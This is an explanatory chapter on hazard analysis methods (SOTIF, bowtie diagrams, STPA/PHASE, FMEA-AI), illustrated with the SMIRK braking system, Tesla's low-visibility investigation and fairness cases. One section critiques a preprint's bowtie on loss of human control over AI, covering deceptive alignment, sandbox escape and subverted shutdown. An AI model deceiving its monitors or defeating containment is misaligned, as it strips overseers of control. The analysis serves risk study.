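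A functional insufficiency is a limit in a function's specification or performance. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns this limit into hazardous behaviour. For example, suppose a car's camera loses contrast when it faces a bright light (the insufficiency). The car turns west at sunset (the triggering condition), and the program doesn't brake for a woman in the road. Separating the two gives the team more options, since it can improve the camera or stop drivers from using the function at sunset.

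The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | A man crosses at noon, and tests show that the car stops | Someone crosses in a carnival costume that nobody tested, and the car stops |
| **Hazardous** | A woman crosses in low sun, and the team knows that the network often misses people then | A man crosses behind a sheet of plywood, and nobody has thought of this |

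The developers' aim is to shrink both hazardous areas. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe the process as a cycle:

1. Specify the function and the conditions in which it will operate.
2. Identify the hazards and judge the possible harm. If the risk is acceptable, record it.
3. Otherwise, look for triggering conditions. If the system's expected response to them isn't good enough, change the function and its requirements, then start again.
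4. Test the system in the known hazardous scenarios.
5. Search for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. If the risk is still too high, change the function again.

A team that discovers the man with the plywood can test the scenario and redesign the function, but the discovery alone doesn't make the car safer. Guidewords help with the search in steps 3 and 5. The estimate in step 5 is the weakest part of the process because no one can measure the unknown hazardous area directly.

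### SMIRK, a published example

SMIRK is an open-source program that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. Borg and colleagues published it with a full safety case for its learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use.

SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car would reach within four seconds. When it finds one, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects anything that doesn't resemble the training images. If the object passes both checks and satisfies a few simple rules, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

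The team chose easy operating conditions: a straight rural road, clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. It identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something that isn't a person, which the team calls ghost braking.

The team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake. This rating is optimistic, since a driver who waits to see whether the program brakes has almost no time left to act. The team rated ghost braking as potentially fatal and almost impossible for a driver to counteract. Real cases can be milder. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the US road safety regulator closed its investigation because it had found little demonstrated hazard to drivers. The harsher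 rating makes sense for SMIRK because it always brakes with full force.

#### Redesign and its side effects

The cycle led to changes in SMIRK. In early tests, the first network mistook cones and spheres for pedestrians too often, and the anomaly detector reduced these errors. The team then found that the detector was unreliable at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 m away.

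Engineers who had not developed the network then tested it on new pictures:

| Measure | Limit | First network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

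The anomaly detector solved the first problem but made misses about 18 times as frequent. In the last row, the written requirement allows at most one miss in 99% of five-image runs, so no more than 1% of runs may contain two or more misses. The results table instead uses a limit of 3%. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but its rate of 2.3% exceeds the written limit of 1%.

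Most of the extra misses were also of one person. The new pictures showed three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. With the anomaly detector switched on, misses of the woman rose from 74 to 87, while misses of the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600. SMIRK then missed him in 3.8% of his pictures, about 30 times the woman's rate. The training pictures included no one in work clothes, which probably explains why the detector rejected him. The average miss rate stayed well below the 7% limit, so checking the requirement did not reveal the higher risk to construction workers, who may well have to stand in the road for their job.

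#### Tests of the whole system

The team also ran SMIRK in complete driving scenarios. They varied the pedestrian's appearance, starting point, distance, speed and direction, and the car's speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. They chose 25 of these, aiming to include every pair of values at least once. Testers often use this shortcut because two conditions occurring together are enough to trigger many faults.

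Six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios can't include them all. Some pairs may have been impossible to stage, but the gap matters because the only scenario with a pedestrian coming straight towards the car had the worst result.

SMIRK started braking in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the head-on case, the pedestrian started 20 m away, and the car was travelling at 58 km/h and hit them at almost the same speed. In the other collision, the pedestrian started 15 m away, and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before impact. Both tests counted as passes because the criterion was that SMIRK start braking. ISO 21448 is meant to address cases like these, where the network recognises the person but the car still hits them.

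SMIRK's evidence is weakest for unknown scenarios. Borg and colleagues point out that nothing appears in their simulated scenes unless they add it to a script. A simulator is good for testing a known difficulty hundreds of times, but it won't produce one that nobody scripted, such as a man carrying a sheet of plywood. The team also states that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### Tesla's driving software in glare, fog and dust

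SMIRK's easy operating conditions are a safeguard only if something stops people from using the function outside them. The investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software (FSD) shows how this safeguard can fail. FSD relies on cameras alone to steer, brake and accelerate while a driver supervises. A separate function should detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened the investigation in October 2024 after a Model Y using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* on CarComplaints.com. NHTSA also had reports of three other crashes.

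NHTSA has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, its highest level of investigation. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either didn't detect that its cameras had lost visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the warning function after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

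In the latest reported step, on 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the American site Electrek, says that one request concerns an internal document whose name translates as "radar saves us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect, and its engineering analysis could end in a recall or in no action.

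These triggering conditions were already known. Any list of difficulties for a camera would start with sun glare and fog, and the regulator calls the conditions "common". If its account is right, the failure lies in the response to a known hazardous scenario. The warning function has its own functional insufficiency, because the software has to detect poor image quality from the degraded image itself.

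A count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles doesn't show that such crashes are rare, because calculating a crash rate requires the distance driven in poor visibility. NHTSA also suspects there were more. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from searching consistently for crashes with FSD in use, so both the company and the regulator are missing some of the feedback they need.

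### How far a car must drive

Developers might hope to find the unknown scenarios by driving until they stop finding new ones. Simple arithmetic shows how much driving that takes. If hazardous events happen at a constant average rate of λ per million km, the probability of seeing none in *d* million km is e^(−λd). Suppose a company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its car has fewer than one event per million km. It must drive far enough that a car with exactly that rate would have no more than a 5% chance of a clean record:

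- e^(−*d*) = 0.05
- *d* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0

The car therefore has to drive about 3 million km without an event. If one event occurs, the required distance rises to about 4.7 million km. A fleet of 100 cars that each cover 500 km a day could drive 3 million km in two months. To claim fewer than one death per 100 million km, the same fleet would have to drive 300 million km without a death, which would take more than 16 years.

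The claim also applies only to driving conditions like those in the test. If low sun accounts for 1% of the distance, 3 million km include only 30,000 km of it. If no events occur over that distance, the test supports a claim of fewer than one event per 10,000 km in low sun, which is 100 times weaker than the overall claim.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) use HAZOP to find hazards and a fault tree to turn a system-wide safety target into a limit on the network's errors. They then estimate the probability that the network misclassifies a random input, taking into account how often each kind of input occurs in use and whether small changes to it alter the network's answer. This is better than averaging over whatever images the team happens to have, but it requires the team to know how often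 each kind of input occurs, and they can't assign a frequency to a scene they haven't imagined.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 applies to any function that senses its surroundings, so it contains little detail on how to build a learned component. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to fill that gap. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among members than a full standard. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and covers safety requirements for AI components, the data used to train and test them, the safety argument, and monitoring after release.

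The main practical change is that engineers specify and verify the data, as they would a brake disc. Borg and colleagues had already worked this way on SMIRK, using a method from the University of York. They required pictures of every type of pedestrian in the operating conditions, and their list of types included male road workers. Yet the construction worker appeared only in the final test pictures, because the team had kept each simulated person in a single data set to make the test independent. A stricter requirement would specify that the training set must include people in work clothes at every distance from 10 to 100 m, and that the test set must show different people in different work clothes.

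## Bowtie diagrams and the management of barriers

The output of a HAZOP can run to hundreds of pages, which few of the people who operate the system will read, so many companies give them one-page bowtie diagrams. Companies long drew these by their own private rules, and CCPS and Energy Institute's *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018) was an attempt to standardise them. (CCPS is the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.)

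### The parts of a bowtie

*Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) defines the parts of a bowtie diagram. The examples here are for the pedestrian-braking car.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An activity or substance that can cause harm | Driving at 50 km/h on a street where people cross |
| Threat | An event that would cause the top event by itself if there were no barriers | A woman walks into the road 40 m ahead |
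| Preventive barrier | Something that stops the threat from causing the top event | Automatic braking |
| Top event | The moment when control of the hazard is lost | The car is closer to a person in its path than the distance it needs to stop |
| Mitigating barrier | Something that prevents or reduces the harm after the top event | A bonnet that gives way under the person's head |
| Consequence | The worst credible outcome | The car hits her at 50 km/h and kills her |
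| Degradation factor | Something that weakens a barrier | Mud on the camera lens |
| Degradation control | Something that counters a degradation factor | A lens washer |

Bowties use "hazard" to mean a source of harm, so the top event here is what the STPA called hazard H-1.

A failed barrier is not a threat. Manton and colleagues point out that failed brakes can't cause a loss of control while the car is parked in a garage. Likewise, a network that can't recognise pedestrians does no harm on an empty road. "The network misses a person" is therefore a degradation factor for the automatic braking, as are most of the other failures in the detector's FMEA.

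### What counts as a barrier

A barrier has to pass three tests:

- **Effective:** it can stop the threat, or greatly reduce the harm, without help from another barrier. It must be strong enough and fast enough.
- **Independent:** neither the threat nor the failure of another barrier on the same path disables it.
- **Auditable:** someone can check that it is in place and works.

An active barrier also has to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. In the car, the camera and network detect the woman, the program decides to brake, and the brakes slow the car. These parts make up one barrier, because the barrier fails if any of them fails. A passive barrier, such as the bonnet, works just by being there.

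Training is not a barrier because it cannot detect the pedestrian or brake. The driver does both, so the driver is the barrier, and training is at most a degradation control that helps the driver do both well. For the same reason, a policy is usually not a barrier. Uber's rule against phones, for example, could not stop the car.

*Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018), a conference paper with the same title as the guide, describes a drilling contractor's bowtie for keeping a well under control. It was drawn up without these tests and had 20 preventive and 32 mitigating "barriers". Managers who see 52 barriers may conclude that an accident is impossible. Applying the tests usually leaves between one and five on each path.

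### The car's bowtie

Automatic braking and the driver are the two preventive barriers against the first threat, a woman who walks into the road 40 m ahead. The second threat is a child who runs out from behind a parked van 15 m ahead. At 50 km/h the car needs 19 m to stop, so the top event occurs as soon as the child appears, and braking cannot prevent it.

The designers could limit the car to 30 km/h beside parked vehicles. It would then need about 8.5 m to stop, which leaves 0.8 s to detect the child and command the brakes. The speed limit and the automatic braking count as one barrier, because even with the limit, the top event follows 0.8 s later unless the car brakes. Few drivers could react in that time, so this path has only one preventive barrier, while the other has two.

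Full braking when it is too late to stop is a mitigating barrier on the right-hand side of the diagram. If the same network triggers this braking, its failure to detect a pedestrian disables a barrier on each side of the top event. A radar could trigger the braking instead, although both barriers would still rely on the same brakes.

### Why independence matters

Suppose the automatic braking and the driver each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

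Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a shared cause that disables both:

- shared failures: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- each barrier's other failures: 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09
- both fail: 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.018

The two barriers fail together about 1.8 times in a hundred, nearly twice the first estimate. If the same cause also disables a third barrier that fails one time in ten, the rate falls only to about 1.1 in a hundred, compared with 0.1 in a hundred if all three were independent. Adding more such barriers can't bring the rate below 1 in a hundred, so removing the shared cause would help more.

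Low sun is a shared cause of barrier failure in the car because it dazzles both the driver and the camera. Suppose the sun is low for 10% of the driving, and each barrier fails 55% of the time then and 5% of the time otherwise. Each still fails 10% of the time on average, but both fail together about 3.3% of the time overall and about 30% of the time in low sun. *ReSonAte* (2021) describes a method for autonomous systems in which the frequency of threats and the success of barriers depend on current conditions. The car could then slow down when its estimated risk rises, provided someone has measured how well each barrier works in low sun.

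### Misuse of a language model

Suppose a company sells access to a language model that can write code for breaking into computer networks. The threat is a criminal who asks for such code, and the consequence is that a hospital loses access to its patient records. A filter that blocks the request is a preventive barrier, and the hospital's backups are a mitigating one. The event that belongs in the middle of the diagram is less obvious.

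| Possible top event | Can the company detect it? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes code that could break into a network | Often | Security testers legitimately need the same code |
| A criminal receives the code | Seldom | The company doesn't know what its users intend |
| A criminal can now do something he couldn't do before | Hardly ever | It depends on what he already knew or could find elsewhere |

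In a chemical plant, loss of control is easy to identify because the liquid is either in the tank or outside it. With an AI model, the event that matters most is very hard to detect, and the easiest one to detect may be harmless. A criminal may also split a request into twenty innocent questions, so that no single answer marks the loss of control.

Whether a barrier is preventive or reactive depends on the choice of top event. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives an example whose top event is an AI providing information on making bioweapons. It lists identity checks on customers and filtering of the model's output as reactive barriers. Both normally act before the user receives anything, so they would prevent this event rather than limit its effects. The example also lists red teaming as a preventive barrier, but red teaming finds weaknesses in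 barriers and doesn't itself stop a user's request.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) suggests events that are easier to identify, such as a model copying itself or users evading limits on how many requests they can send. However, a user who evades a request limit may still be far from harming anyone.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" as the top event in its illustrative bowtie. The mitigating barriers include human oversight and an internationally coordinated shutdown. Human oversight can hardly be relied on once people have lost effective control, so that barrier isn't independent of the top event. The bowtie would be more useful with an earlier top event, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access while people can still shut it down.

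### A probability for the loss of human control

A June 2026 preprint, which is not peer reviewed, attaches probabilities to a bowtie. The top event is human loss of control over advanced AI by 2070, for which the preprint reports a median probability of 12.8%.

The preprint models six threats, each with a base probability and two or three preventive barriers. One threat is deceptive alignment, in which an AI appears to share its developers' goals but doesn't. The preprint assigns this threat a base probability of 0.2 and assumes that its three barriers fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, so the path adds 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7%, to the total. The six paths add up to about 12.4%. A simulation repeats the calculation 1,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range around its original value, and produces the median of 12.8% and a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

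The inputs are mostly guesses based on other people's guesses. According to the preprint's notes, 11 of the 17 preventive barriers have "no direct quote" to support the value or its range. The 60% failure rate for sandboxing, which confines an AI to an isolated computer, comes partly from games in which one person played an AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. The preprint also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten risk from unaligned AI as support for a threat, several barriers and a consequence. His figure is for the final catastrophe, so it can't show how often any one barrier would fail.

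The preprint's result agrees with expert estimates, but this is weak confirmation because the result is based on many of the same estimates. The preprint nevertheless presents the agreement as reassuring.

The narrow interval is also misleading. The result is about 4% with every input at the low end of its stated range and about 30% with every input at the high end. The simulation rarely comes near either figure because it draws each input separately, so high and low values tend to cancel out. Real errors may not cancel out, since an expert who is too optimistic about one barrier may be too optimistic about all of them. Even changing only the base probabilities of the threats, as the preprint's sensitivity test does, moves the result between 8.2% and 17.9%.

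The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, as the preprint acknowledges. If the barriers on each path failed together as often as their stated rates allow, the same base values would give about 38%. That is an extreme case, but an AI able to deceive its monitors might well defeat several barriers at once.

The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 if control is lost, which seems to be a mistake. Its formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% probability of losing control, even though the figure is meant to assume that control is already lost. Without that factor, the base values give about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six consequences that could occur together. The 1.85 figure therefore doesn't support the preprint's claim that mitigation would catch most of the harm.

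The structure also breaks the rules for barriers. It lists "subverted shutdown" as a threat, although this is a failed barrier, and international governance as a barrier, although governance doesn't detect or stop anything by itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that for catastrophic AI risks, people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters. More simulation runs can't settle either dispute. The 12.8% is best read as the result of one set of assumptions, not as a measurement of the risk.

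### Managing barriers in operation

Bowties are more useful for tracking existing barriers. Manton and colleagues recommend giving each barrier one owner, a named role responsible for making sure it works. This would expose controls without a named owner, like those Carlucci and colleagues found.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish a barrier's strength as designed from its condition today, and suggest showing the condition by colour. For the car's automatic braking, the colours might mean:

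| Colour | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Works as intended | It passed its latest tests |
| Yellow | Works below its intended level | Worn brake pads lengthen the stopping distance |
| Red | Not available | The camera is broken |
| White | No current information | The car has a new network that nobody has tested on the road |
| Black | Switched off | The driver disabled it because it kept braking for shadows |

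White matters most for a learned component, because every retraining should turn the barrier white until someone repeats the tests.

At regular reviews, the team asks how the threats have changed, what condition the barriers are in, and whether it is safe to continue. It then decides whether to add temporary barriers and which repairs come first. At Uber, Volvo's emergency braking would have been marked black, and the team would have had to ask what replaced it. Johnson and colleagues advise against elaborate numerical scores because they take a lot of time and people can manipulate them.

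They also warn about dashboards that claim to show barriers in real time. A barrier may appear green because it was healthy when someone last entered data, months or years ago. A green barrier may also be only just above the limit for red.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI developers, without using bowties. One person owns each risk, and the developer sets measurable targets for the safeguards against it, such as how often containment succeeds. If the model becomes capable enough to require a target that the developer can't meet, development stops until the developer can meet it. These targets give the owner something more definite to act on than a dashboard colour, although containment tests can be just as out of date.

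### Gradual and interacting causes

In *Nancy's White Papers*, Leveson calls bowties the "least powerful and least useful" modelling language available, because they reduce accidents to linear chains and leave out the most important causes. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of the chemical plant at Bhopal in India. The plant had many layers of protection, but poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them, and some, including refrigeration, had been turned off.

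CCPS and Energy Institute reply that a bowtie doesn't assume any particular theory of how accidents happen. Analysts can use STAMP to work out why a barrier might weaken and add the cause to the diagram as a degradation factor. In their guide, the two organizations warn that underfunding or late maintenance can weaken many barriers at once. They also say that bowtie analysis is not a method for identifying hazards, which concedes much of Leveson's case. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Leveson developed STPA and one of the two firms that wrote the guide sells bowtie software.

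The reply works for Bhopal, where a review of each barrier's condition should have revealed that the refrigeration was off. It works less well for the Tempe crash, because a bowtie would show the automation and the operator as separate barriers even though the operator's attention depended on the automation. The team could add "operator stops watching" as a degradation factor, but it would have to discover that dependence by other means.

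Gradual loss of control, which led Carlucci and colleagues to reject bowties, is even harder to draw as a bowtie because there may be no moment to put in the centre. A company could instead choose a threshold, such as the point at which an agent produces more code than its reviewers can check. The barriers would then have a defined event to prevent, and their owners could measure against it, but the company may start to lose control before the agent reaches the threshold.

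## Analysing discrimination and other social harms

Unfair treatment, like a gradual loss of control, rarely has a single moment to put at the centre of a bowtie. STPA suits it better because it starts from losses, but stakeholders first have to agree on what the loss is. This is harder than for physical harms such as a car hitting a pedestrian, which everyone agrees is a loss. People disagree about which differences between groups are unfair, and about whether a company that sells a drawing tool owes anything to the illustrators the tool puts out of work.

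### Why these losses are harder to analyse

A hypothetical program predicts which defendants will reoffend. In each of two groups, it flags 80% of the people who reoffend and 20% of those who don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% |

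The program is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means that a flag should be equally reliable for everyone. No designer can satisfy both definitions as long as the program wrongly flags some people and the groups reoffend at different rates. A team that writes "loss of justice" on its list hasn't yet decided which definition the program must meet. Gradient Institute's *Assessing AI fairness in finance* similarly says that financial firms' questions about fairness have no uncontested answers and can't be answered without ethical judgement.

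Social harm can also build up from outputs that are harmless one at a time. Suppose half of a country's doctors are women, but only 40% of the doctors that a text-to-image tool draws are. A user who asks for 16 pictures and gets six women instead of eight has no reason to report a problem. Someone has to count hundreds of pictures to notice the difference, so the team has to define the hazard in terms of the tool's whole output over a period, not a single picture. The team must also decide whether the right share is an equal split, the current share in the profession, or something else.

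The people harmed may not be users. A woman demeaned in a video may never have heard of the tool that generated it, and an illustrator who loses a commission usually won't know why. If the company learns about problems only from user complaints, it won't hear from either of them.

### How PHASE adapts STPA

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to cover such losses. Their guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), keeps the four steps but changes what analysts look for in each:

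1. **Losses and boundary.** Analysts list the stakeholders and their values, then look for three kinds of loss: safety-critical ones such as death, performance-related ones such as lost money or reputation, and sociotechnical ones such as lost privacy or justice. They draw the boundary around a process, such as preparing the data or using the product, because developers have more control over these than over what a model learns.
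2. **Control structure.** A component can change its place in the diagram. If a hospital lets physicians ignore an alarm, the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm system becomes a controller above the physician.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** The four STPA categories remain. Analysts look in particular for malfunctions, for poor design decisions or misuse, and for bad coordination between teams.
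4. **Loss scenarios.** Analysts also ask whether retraining, updates or new uses could change what the system does faster than anyone updates the safeguards.

The second change is the most useful, because a hospital manager can turn advice into a command without changing the software. The fourth is less new than the researchers claim when they call such scenarios unique to AI, because STAMP already covers systems that drift out of their safe limits. Their case summaries also contain hardly any examples of these scenarios, perhaps because two of the three systems were still research projects that no patient depended on.

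### The three cases

| | Sepsis warning | Insulin controller | Storyboard tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | A linear regression estimates a premature infant's risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection | An agent trained by trial and reward sets the doses for an artificial pancreas | A text-to-image model draws scenes for a filmmaker |
| **Human role** | A physician makes the decision | Nobody approves each dose | An artist writes prompts and picks pictures |
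| **Hazard** | The physician diagnoses sepsis too late | The patient gets more insulin than they need | The training data doesn't represent people diversely |
| **Unsafe control action** | The physician doesn't order a blood test when the infant has sepsis | The agent sets a dose that is too large for the patient's glucose level | The responsible-AI team gives the product team its filtering requirements too late |
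| **Loss scenario** | No alarm sounds, so the physician believes the risk is low | A faulty glucose monitor gives the agent a wrong reading | The responsible-AI team has too many reviews to do, so the product team uses its default filters |

The sepsis system, from a Dutch hospital, is meant to warn physicians before they suspect an infection. One hazard is that its training data includes measurements that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could learn to detect the physician's suspicion, and would then warn too late to be useful. A component test might not reveal this, since the model would score well on past records.

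The same case shows how easily an analysis can leave out unfairness. In one loss scenario, a model treats some groups of patients unfairly. The scenario labels this as loss five, "equity", but loss five on the list is quality, and equity isn't listed.

Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions for the insulin controller in operation, none of them directly related to social or ethical risk. When they moved the boundary of the analysis to the design of the agent, they found a scenario in which developers train it on too narrow a range of simulated patients and it doses underrepresented groups badly. A team that studies only the device would see an overdose as an ordinary malfunction. To recognise discrimination, the team would also have to ask which patients get the overdoses, and it had no reason to do so within the first boundary.

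Rismani and colleagues report that the kind of model affected where they could usefully draw the boundary. The insulin agent was plainly the controller while it ran, so they could analyse its commands directly. Nobody could see inside the text-to-image model or steer it directly, and people could use it for almost anything. The researchers therefore analysed what people did before and after it ran: preparing data, setting filters, writing prompts and deciding to publish. The regression could be an adviser or a controller, depending on hospital policy.

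These differences may not come from the models, because the three cases also differ in their purpose and in what people do. A hospital could just as well require its staff to follow a neural network's output. Separating the causes would require analysing the same job done by different kinds of model.

The guideline has had little testing. Rismani and colleagues taught a first version in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems, presented it at workshops, and revised it in response to comments. They say the pilot helped to validate PHASE, but they report no figures on what the students found and no comparison with ordinary STPA. The three cases don't test the guideline either, because the researchers used them to write it. For the two medical cases, they relied on published work and the systems' developers or other specialists, so no patient or parent helped to choose the losses.

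### FMEA and STPA on a text-to-image tool

The storyboard case comes from an earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which applied FMEA and ordinary STPA to three stages in the life of a text-to-image tool. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who had developed, evaluated or managed such models. The lead researcher then did all six analyses, each of which took 10 to 12 hours.

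| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters for prompts and pictures | 14 | 16 |
| Making a storyboard | 11 | 9 |

Both columns total 47, but this doesn't mean the methods are equally good. The lists are deliberately incomplete, and one person led both analyses, so an idea from one could easily end up in the other.

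The best finding came from examining the data preparation step by step. One step removes captions that aren't in English. A filter with an outdated vocabulary would also remove captions containing new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. The training data would then lack the pictures with those captions, so the model would be worse at drawing what the words describe and the tool would be less useful to artists from those groups. The researchers found this problem with both methods and had not seen it discussed elsewhere. They did not check whether any real filter removes such words, so it is still a hypothesis.

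Using STPA, the researchers found additional problems between teams. One was the late filtering requirements. Another was that the product team might get no feedback from the filter that screens finished pictures, so it would keep adjusting the model without knowing what the filter blocked. In the FMEA, the researchers had examined steps and components one by one, which gave them less reason to ask how the teams communicated.

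The published FMEA rows for the last two stages rely on user feedback or user testing to control every failure. These controls may work for a filmmaker whose harmless prompt the filter rejects. They can't detect harm to someone who only appears in the film, and an artist who gave up on the tool because it couldn't draw her culture may not complain.

### FMEA with groups and claims

An ordinary FMEA row gives a failure one severity score for everybody. In *FMEA-AI*, Li and Chignell (2022) instead have analysts name the user groups and identify which of them a failure affects disproportionately. Analysts score likelihood and severity using a definition of fairness as the proportional satisfaction of claims, meaning that people with equally strong claims to something should get it to the same degree. Everyone in the road has an equal claim to be detected by the pedestrian-braking car, so the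 network is unfair to wheelchair users if it misses them more often than adults on foot, even if its average detection rate is high.

This is a smaller change than PHASE, and a company that already uses FMEA could adopt it without drawing a control structure. It also gives the company a list of separate failures to fix, whereas most impact assessments give a regulator one risk level for the whole system. *TAI-PRM*, another adaptation of FMEA, adds "e-risks", which arise when developers neglect values or social and legal constraints.

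Li and Chignell call their definition objective, but someone still has to judge how strong each claim is. Kroll and colleagues describe an American program that chose patients for extra care and used past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients spent far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still didn't see the problem. If the developers had also used past costs to measure the strength of patients' claims, an FMEA could have rated the program fair.

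The team also has to name the right groups. A team that listed groups by sex, age and ethnicity would not have found SMIRK's problem with construction workers. The scores still need a common scale. For the text-to-image study, Rismani and colleagues borrowed a scale from the car industry, so an analyst had to rate a demeaning picture on one meant for vehicle defects.

### Who decides which losses count

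Supporters value these methods mainly because they connect a harm to the people who could prevent it. If a sepsis warning contributes to a misdiagnosis, an analyst can follow the loss scenario back to a data team that left something out, a badly trained model, a physician who misread the warning, or several of these at once. An accuracy test of the model could miss the physician's error or a combination of causes. Kroll and colleagues also want companies to make requirements and responsibilities traceable, but they warn about organisations that perform risk management as an end in itself. A company could do this with PHASE by filling in every table without changing anything else.

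The objection is that analysts can trace only the losses on their list, which they usually write themselves. PHASE's worked example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The four losses in the example are the developer's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility and privacy. The defendant's liberty is missing, unless "justice" covers it. In one unsafe control action, the judge enters incorrect information, and one possible reason is that the program doesn't check what judges type. An engineer could fix that with a better form. The analysis doesn't cover whether a court should use such predictions at all, because the system inside its boundary already includes their use. Someone who saw only the diagram of judge and program could easily think data entry was the main problem.

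The usual reply is that stakeholders can set the losses themselves. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend community-based methods for this, and suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their results. They admit that analysts' values affect the outcome, but argue that a written list lets people see and challenge omissions. This is a fair point, since an illustrator can object to a loss missing from the list more easily than to an unwritten assumption.

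The text-to-image study shows the limits of this reply. Its researchers consulted artists, and their paper mentions artists' fears for their livelihoods and their concern about companies training models on their work. Neither became one of the study's six losses, which were creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The recruitment may partly explain this, because the researchers invited only artists who had already worked with such models, which left out anyone who refused to use them. The boundary of their analysis also began after the pictures had been collected, so it excluded the question of the artists' consent.

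Outsiders also can't challenge an omission unless they can read the list, and companies tend to keep such documents confidential. Even if all the stakeholders take part, they may want opposite things. For example, a filmmaker with a small budget wants cheap storyboards, but the illustrator who used to draw them doesn't. PHASE calls for analysts to bring out such conflicts and for stakeholders to reach a consensus, but it has no rule for what to do if they can't.

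Adding the illustrator's income to the list would call for a different kind of remedy. She loses work when the tool does what its designers intended, so better filters and earlier meetings won't help her. The company could pay the artists whose pictures trained the model, or decide not to sell the tool for storyboards. The company's leaders or a legislature would normally make such decisions, and neither appears in the study's control structures.

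## From hazards to requirements and a hazard log

A list of hazards improves safety only once someone turns each finding into a requirement that states what a part of the system must do and how well. A good requirement is specific enough for a test to show whether the system meets it. "The network must be accurate" is too vague to test because it doesn't define which results count as failure.

### From a loss to a test

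The following chain starts from one STPA finding for the pedestrian-braking car. The speeds and distances are for 50 km/h on a dry road, and the limit of 1 in 1,000 is illustrative.

| Step | For the car |
|---|---|
| Loss | Death or injury of someone outside the car |
| Hazard | The car is closer to a person in its path than the distance it needs to stop |
| Constraint | The car must keep at least its stopping distance from any person in its path |
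| System requirement | The program must command full braking at least 1.4 s before the car would reach a person |
| Detector requirement | The network must mark the person in three successive images, starting at least 22 m away, in all but 1 in 1,000 encounters in each listed condition |
| Data requirement | The training pictures must show adults, children, wheelchair users and people bending down, at 10 to 60 m, at noon, in low sun, in rain and at night. The test pictures must show different people in the same conditions |
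| Test | 3,000 encounters in each condition without a late mark |
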